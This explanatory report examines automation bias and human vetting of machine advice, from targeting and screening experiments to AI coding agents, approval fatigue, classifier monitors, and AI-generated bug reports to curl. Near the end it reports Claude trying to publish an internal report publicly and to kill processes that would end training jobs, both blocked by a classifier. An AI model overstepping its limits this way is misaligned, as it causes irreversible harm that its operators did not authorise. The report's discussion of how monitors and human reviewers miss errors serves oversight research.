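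In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to give up a correct estimate. This was no more frequent under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger, an effect that a simple count of errors would miss. The experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and they gave it more weight under time pressure.

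The newest evidence comes from *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), in which 40 experienced freelance developers had either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded what each developer did and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The tools saved 45% of the steps in the one-hour group and 31% in the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference. The one-hour group handed the AI more subtasks and reused its output more directly.

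That result is somewhat circular, because the researchers assumed from earlier work that time pressure increases reliance, then used the difference between the groups to argue that their new measure works. A simpler measure, the share of AI-written code that developers kept, was 15% against 5%, but with 20 people in each group that difference could be chance. The study also measured how work was divided, not how many of the AI's errors got through. Developers who handed over more work tended to understand their finished programs less well, although a few used the AI to learn and understood them well.

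At least one experiment found the opposite. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites earlier work in which people were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's advice when they had more time. That makes sense if they had already made up their minds, because reconsidering takes time.

Overall, deadlines reduce accuracy more consistently than they increase deference. A decent machine cannot be relied on to compensate for the shorter time, because in several of these experiments people with an aid still did worse than the aid alone.

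### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

As machines make fewer mistakes, the people who review their output must look for errors that rarely occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

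Suppose reviewers of target files behaved the same way towards wrong candidates, and 10,000 candidates came in.

| Share of candidates that are wrong | Wrong candidates | Share of them missed | Wrong candidates approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The more accurate machine still leads to far fewer wrong approvals, but they fall only about twelvefold while wrong candidates fall fiftyfold. An office that tested its reviewers on a set with many errors would therefore overestimate how well they catch errors in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

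Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned the result in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. They argued that many of the misses were accidental key presses by people who had got used to pressing "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then tested harder images resembling luggage, and people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct their answers. An "undo" button is easy to add and seems worth having, but it won't help a reviewer who never saw the problem.

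The effect occurs in working radiologists as well as in students in a laboratory. In the best test, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

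An earlier laboratory study found no such effect. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied how common several abnormalities were in chest images, from 2% to 28%, and saw no significant change in performance, but they measured performance by how well readers could tell normal from abnormal images. Wolfe's group later concluded that rarity mostly changes the threshold, meaning how much evidence people need before they report an abnormality, and does not change that ability. Readers can therefore miss more cancers when cancer is rare without becoming less skilled.

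Rarity also affects how people treat alarms. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 working airport screeners with simulated software that flags explosives, and the screeners' willingness to follow an alarm depended on how often the alarms were right. This gives some support to Axelsson's guess about security officers who face mostly false alarms. The screeners' response was sensible, and training people to obey every alarm would not improve on it. In a related simulation, alarms also misled screeners, who missed more knives when the software had marked another part of the bag.

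### Do people reverse correct judgements?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how people respond when a machine disagrees with them. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall whether it was enemy or civilian and say how confident they were. They then heard a robot's answer, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot said it was fallible, and its answers were in fact random.

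| | Experiment 1, in a laboratory | Experiment 2, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their judgement when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants reversed their decisions about whether to fire in 62% of disagreements in the first experiment and 67% in the second, about as often as they reversed their judgements. They could take as long as they liked to answer, so people can defer heavily to a machine even without time pressure. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and a humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that displayed text. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

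The word "overtrust" is a little harsh on the participants. Nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so they had no direct way to learn that the robot's answers were random. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and anyone who believes this should usually switch when the two disagree. Their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A robot that is right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who is right 72% of the time on about four of the 12 trials, if their errors were independent. A random robot would disagree on about six, a difference few people would notice.

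The deference was also partly selective. Participants gave up wrong judgements more readily than right ones, and those who stood firm had been more confident to begin with. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The experiment shows how easily a machine of unknown quality can sway people who are unsure, but an officer who has a record of the machine's past errors might behave differently.

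People may also resist a machine more when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But these were written self-reports, whereas Holbrook's team recorded what people did. A label such as "launcher" also seems technical, even when someone's life depends on it.

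### Does experience help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They could then change their answer after seeing advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst.

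Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate is not directly comparable with Holbrook's much higher figures because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant. If the advice disagreed about half the time and participants hardly ever dropped an answer it had confirmed, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements.

People who knew a little about AI were more likely to follow its advice than those who knew the least or the most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners in other fields. The 16% estimate is uncertain because only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

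Background in AI also explained very little of who switched. Respondents switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, which had shorter time limits and more heavily obscured aircraft, but the design does not separate the effects of the two. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* similarly found that people sought more help from automation in difficult tasks, where wrong cues could hinder them. When told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, respondents followed human analysts slightly more often than AI. Much of the apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

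The respondents were also poor at the task. In practice rounds, with clear images and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are almost guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The survey is good evidence about attitudes to AI across countries, but not about what a trained analyst would do.

Studies of professionals have produced mixed results. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. But Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that air traffic controllers also did significantly worse when their automation was imperfect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 experiment in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced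 ones to overlook problems that the automation had not flagged. In another experiment, experts followed a detection aid's advice more than novices did but gained less from it.

These results are consistent if skill at the task and experience with the machine have opposite effects on whether people catch errors. People who can do the task well unaided have a reason to overrule bad advice, but years of using a reliable machine also teach people that checking it is usually a waste of time. Rank and years of service reflect both, so they don't reliably predict who will catch an error.

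### Which remedies worked?

Some evidence supports asking reviewers to judge before they see the advice. In the luggage experiments with limits of 4.5 and nine seconds, judging first reduced the effect of the deadline on people who had an aid. But it takes time. In an experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the advice came first. Judging first is also not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants, the survey respondents and the pathologists all did so, and many still gave up correct answers. An office could record the first judgement and send disagreements to another person, but none of these experiments tested that.

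The sensor-to-shooter experiment is the main support for showing people evidence instead of a verdict. Showing evidence may add little time, since in the 2012 version the group that checked the distances more often was also slightly faster when the advice was wrong. But people may not read evidence they have to ask for, as the neglected button showed.

An explanation from the machine is different from evidence. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that AI explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Telling people why the machine fails can also fail to help. In one luggage simulation, participants who were told this took longer and detected no more than those who were not.

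Planted test cases have better support, provided that reviewers learn how they did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to make people more alert to rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded by interrupting the search with short sessions in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. People then continued to search well for a while after targets became rare again.

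If ten of 1,000 candidates are wrong, planting 100 more wrong ones raises the share of wrong candidates from 1% to 10%. In the tool-search experiment, a change of that size was associated with a fall in misses from 30% to 16%. The planted cases would take up about 9% of the reviewers' time. These estimates assume that reviewers can't recognise the planted cases as tests, which would be difficult to ensure for long in a small office.

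Adding a second reviewer is the most expensive remedy because it doubles the staff time, and the benefit depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each misses 30% of errors independently, 9% of errors will get past both. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews, whose members both watched the same machine, were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from the automation or overlook an event it had not reported. In that experiment, training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they overlooked unreported events.

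### From the laboratory to a command post

Many of the participants had no relevant training and no stake in the outcome. Holbrook's first experiment used a university sample and the second an online one, and the researchers wrote that their task bears no resemblance to real procedures for detecting threats. An intelligence analyst knows what a launcher looks like and can call a colleague. Participants mostly had to answer immediately, whereas the missile-warning officers of 1980 could treat an alarm as unresolved and hold a conference. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how well people would perform in a well-run office.

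People may not catch more of a machine's errors when lives are at stake. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants in the high-stakes condition took longer to decide but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although this difference was not statistically significant. Someone who is afraid of making a serious mistake may feel safer agreeing with the machine. No experiment can reproduce the stakes of an airstrike, so it is a guess that people would behave the same way in war.

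These experiments probably overstate how well people check machine recommendations, because the sessions were short and the errors frequent. The survey had ten rounds and Holbrook's task had 12, which is too few for boredom or habit to set in. The Israeli officer B. described checking more carefully at first and stopping after finding that Lavender was usually right. The aids in the targeting and luggage tasks were wrong 15% to 40% of the time, often enough to keep people suspicious. If a modern system is wrong once in 100 or 1,000 cases, a reviewer may go for days without seeing an error, and most of these experiments give little evidence of whether the reviewer would catch the next one.

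The hospital study avoided many of these problems by testing real staff during their ordinary work, on cases with known answers. It needed only 50 planted cancers over nine months, or little more than one a week. A targeting command could run a similar test with old files whose errors have since been discovered, as long as it could reliably remove each planted file before anyone acted on it.

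## Field data from AI agents: approvals, code review and bug reports

People who oversee AI agents do three main kinds of vetting. They approve an agent's actions, such as a command that deletes files, before the agent takes them. They review finished code before it becomes part of a program. They also assess reports of software flaws, many of which AI models now find, to work out which flaws are real and how serious they are. Most commands take seconds to check, but a flaw report can take days.

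Data from 2025 and 2026 show strain in approvals, code review and bug reports. People who approve agents' actions often stop checking them closely. Programmers who sort bug reports do read them carefully, but run out of time. The evidence on code review is thinner.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but pay less attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the requests according to figures quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

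Neither figure alone shows that users were careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. Users who approve 97% would be rejecting 30 times as many commands as safety requires, and they may still be approving the dangerous ones.

When Claude proposes a whole plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a sound plan because it solves the wrong problem, a judgment that is closer to validation than to vetting.

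People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions. People with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted Claude more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the general direction of the work. An interruption often comes after the command has run, so this approach is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo. Some of the change may also come from people switching off a default they never wanted.

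By the summer, many users had stopped seeing most of the prompts. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Without a new kind of check, these users often had none.

### The planted commands

Researchers can plant test cases to distinguish careful approval from careless approval. Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what the vendor was measuring.

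Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is little better than the 3% they would have caught by rejecting 3% of all prompts at random.

Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", which has since replaced most of the prompts. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for permission each time. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar arrangement, which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes as handing the final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

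The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share caught to 89.6%, but a person would have had to read every prompt.

This experiment is strong evidence that clicking through prompts is a weak check, though it comes from a company that wanted to remove the prompts. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people working on their own projects may be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly because the testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared differed from the others. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught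 every dangerous command. The classifier seems to be selective in ordinary use, since only about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block.

Anthropic's data from real sessions are weaker evidence. They cover sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and a model did the grading. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

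### Reviewing finished code

Removing the prompts moves some of the checking to a later stage, the review of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which somebody normally reviews before it goes in. Engineering teams at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, leave agents running overnight and receive finished pull requests in the morning. Companies that use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests per user, by Anthropic's count. Users who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive, so the mode may not have caused the whole increase. If it did, and the reviewers' hours stayed the same, a reviewer who used to have 60 minutes for each pull request now has 48.

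To find out whether code review has worsened, researchers would need to follow pull requests from submission, recording how long reviewers spent on each one and what defects appeared later. The acceptance rate has the same weakness as the approval rate, and a count of pull requests, such as Anthropic's, is even weaker evidence.

The free program curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests within about a month (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). Many came with long AI-written explanations, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the change their agent had made. He gave no acceptance or defect figures, so this is only one experienced maintainer's impression. It agrees, however, with the experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues,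 in which developers who handed over more work tended to understand their programs less well.

The author of a change used to be its first reviewer and could answer questions about it. If the contributor does not understand the code, the project loses that check, and the maintainer may be the first person to think about the change. Tests help, and Osmani describes developers relying increasingly on evidence that an agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. But if the agent misunderstood the task, it can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the incorrect code will pass.

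curl responded by limiting every contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. A contributor with two open has to wait until the maintainers have dealt with one, so the reviewers' speed now limits how much any one person can send. This resembles the maximum load per reviewer that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes. It does not limit how many people contribute, though, and it cannot stop other work from taking up the reviewers' time. In June, Stenberg had apologised to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*.

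### From false reports to too many true ones

In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week. Its security team had seven members, and several of them spent hours to days assessing each report, according to Stenberg (2025), *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

That year, fewer than 5% of the reports described a real vulnerability, compared with about 15% before. Chatbots had fabricated many of the others. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one about a function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. According to the Linux news site LWN, the curl project tried several remedies. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and three or four said they had before people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders did little because they could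 open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

The false reports then almost disappeared, while the total number rose. By April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who submitted worthless reports, but better models must account for much of the improvement. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October, AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports, and that they were typically accurate.

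Curl received twice as many reports, and the share describing real vulnerabilities at least tripled, so the maintainers had at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. A false report needs no more work once somebody has rejected it. For a real one, the maintainers have to write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, prepare a public advisory and agree on all this with the reporter. In his October talk, Stenberg said that better reports take longer to process, although the fix itself is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Curl's extra work came largely from reports that were right, whereas the extra candidates in the targeting examples were dangerous because some were wrong.

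One Thursday in May 2026, the curl project received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), published later that month, describes a mental burden that no one on the team had experienced before. According to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*, the project closed its reporting channels from 1 July to 3 August and called the break the "curl summer of bliss".

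The surge in reports continued despite the break. For several days in October, about ten new reports arrived each day, roughly 20 times the rate of September 2025. If each report took four hours to handle, that would be full-time work for five people, not counting the time needed for fixes.

curl then changed its procedure so that, from 26 October, people had to submit less serious vulnerabilities in public. In Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the stated hope is that more people will help to assess and fix them, although the work per report stays the same. The cost is that attackers also see the flaws a little earlier. curl cannot simply ignore minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal and another organisation may then issue the CVE.

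### A real bug is not always a vulnerability

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The project had asked to take part. Stenberg (2026) published the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
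| Completely wrong | 1 |

The AI was right that something needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but it was right to call the problem a vulnerability in only 11%. In targeting terms, most of the reports would pass vetting because they described a real defect, but the response they proposed was disproportionate. AI models often find strange combinations of settings that make curl misbehave but that no real application uses. Recognizing this requires knowing how people use curl, which is hard to learn from the code alone.

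The wrong report shows why somebody still had to read all 45. It described the problem backwards and recommended a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Nearly two weeks after the email, 11 of the reported bugs still needed attention. Some of the AI's suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix.

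The 11% is not directly comparable with April's 15% to 16%, because curl had since raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The Israeli officers described lowering their threshold when they ran short of targets. A stricter threshold saves the curl team work on advisories, and the team can still fix bugs that fall below it.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which shows where the backlog is. The table compares it with the May count in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

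| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Share of those that the firms judged valid | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Candidates that the firms had not checked | 21,119 | 31,590 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the firms checked about 27 candidates a day, while the models found about 91. At 27 a day, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog even if the models found nothing new. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. The counts may not cover the same models, and fixes always lag behind reports, but neither is enough to explain gaps this large. Anthropic calls independent human review the rate-limiting step.

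By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. Maintainers get these reports sooner but must vet them themselves.

The 94.2% cannot be applied to the unchecked candidates, because the firms give priority to those that look most serious. It also includes flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code normally cannot be reached. The firms and the curl maintainers may therefore agree more than 94% and 11% suggest. Both found that more than nine in ten reports described something real, but they defined success differently.

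### When a machine can check the result

High volume need not weaken vetting if a machine can do it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that an AI should prove its code correct instead of leaving people to review it. A proof checker is a small program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If a model produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker's accuracy also doesn't decline over a long proof or when errors become rare.

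Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The team started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Software converted each test into a mathematical statement, and Claude wrote a proof that the statement holds for every input of up to 64 megabytes, not just the ones someone has tried. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

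Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, which would take 50,000 hours at one line per second, or about 25 years of full-time work. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, because an attempted proof fails where the program can crash. For this kind of property, the usual trade-off between speed and care has largely disappeared.

A person still has to check what Claude proved. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks within a model of one type of processor and of Linux (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)). An application that calls the library in another way may fall outside the proof.

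A program can also be insecure without crashing. Most of the flaws with published CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, which this kind of proof is good at excluding. But one of the worst let an outsider become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat while the server kept running normally. To exclude that flaw, someone would have to write down correctly who is allowed to do what.

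For example, suppose a sorting program's specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about AI-written proofs: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to a meaningful specification, and whether that specification captures what people wanted. Software can help with the second by looking for proofs that never mention the specification. It cannot settle the third from the proof's form, because a condition that is always true can appear in the right place under a sensible name. Checking a target against an outdated database has much the same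 problem.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who gave a Claude model a couple of short prompts and got 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not a way to establish whether the code is correct. Their company sells verification expertise, so it benefits if the remaining human work is hard. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

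The human work that remains is usually much smaller, because a specification tends to be far shorter than its proof. In the extreme case, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to prove a one-line statement that mathematicians have agreed on for centuries. "This program does not crash" is nearly as easy to agree on, and the same wording works for all 239 entry points. Specifying what a payroll program should do takes many pages, and the people who use it may disagree about them. The amount of human checking therefore grows with the number of different guarantees people want, and hardly at all with the number of lines that AI writes.

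### How far the comparison with targeting goes

Four features of the targeting record appear in agent pipelines as well.

- Flow: candidates arrive faster than people can check them, and much of the flow is somebody's choice. Anthropic can decide how many projects to scan, and curl could leave the scanning service, as a command can decide how many planned targets it wants.
- Deadlines: attackers with AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so the time between disclosure and attack is shrinking (InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)). Maintainers do not set that deadline. They can close their inbox for a month, but attackers can keep looking.
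- Stale reference data: a rule that lets an agent run certain commands is a stored approval. It stays in force after the project has changed, much as an old database entry kept the Minab school on a list of military sites.
- Weak feedback: a user who approves a dangerous command that happens to do no harm learns that approving is safe. Many of the bugs that AI finds have never troubled a user, so a maintainer who wrongly dismisses one may not hear of it until someone exploits it.

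The comparison is weakest where people can undo a mistake. If an agent overwrites a scratch file or makes a bad change to code, someone can usually restore the earlier version, but no one can reverse a missile strike. Auto mode uses this difference by concentrating on irreversible actions. The missile-warning officers did the same when they started the bombers' engines but went no further.

But some agent actions are just as final. At Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to the company's drive had failed. Deleting the report would have achieved little once strangers had copied it. In another case, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended large training jobs. The targeting record is a better guide to such actions than experience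 with ordinary code.

Maintainers also have the advantage of being able to test a reported flaw. AI-written reports often include a short program that triggers the problem, so a maintainer can run it as often as necessary, without harming anyone, and see whether curl crashes. This is close to independent confirmation, because the result depends on curl itself and not on the AI's description of it. An analyst with a picture of a covered truck has no similar test. The test can't show whether the crash matters, though, and that was where the curl maintainers' assessments mostly differed from the findings of Anthropic's scanner.

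Finally, people can check a random sample. If reviewers drew 300 of Anthropic's 31,590 unchecked candidates at random and found that 94% were valid, they would know the true share to within about three percentage points. A sample of 300 would also be enough for a backlog ten times as large. Investigators could sample past airstrikes too, but they would often struggle to establish who had been in a building, and they could not help the people already killed. With software, if a sample contains too many errors, someone can still stop a release or withdraw a batch of reports. Sampling is less useful when a single error can do great harm, since a sample of 300 will probably miss a dangerous command that occurs once in 10,000. Sampling also doesn't fix the flaws, and about 4,500 reported flaws were still unfixed in November.
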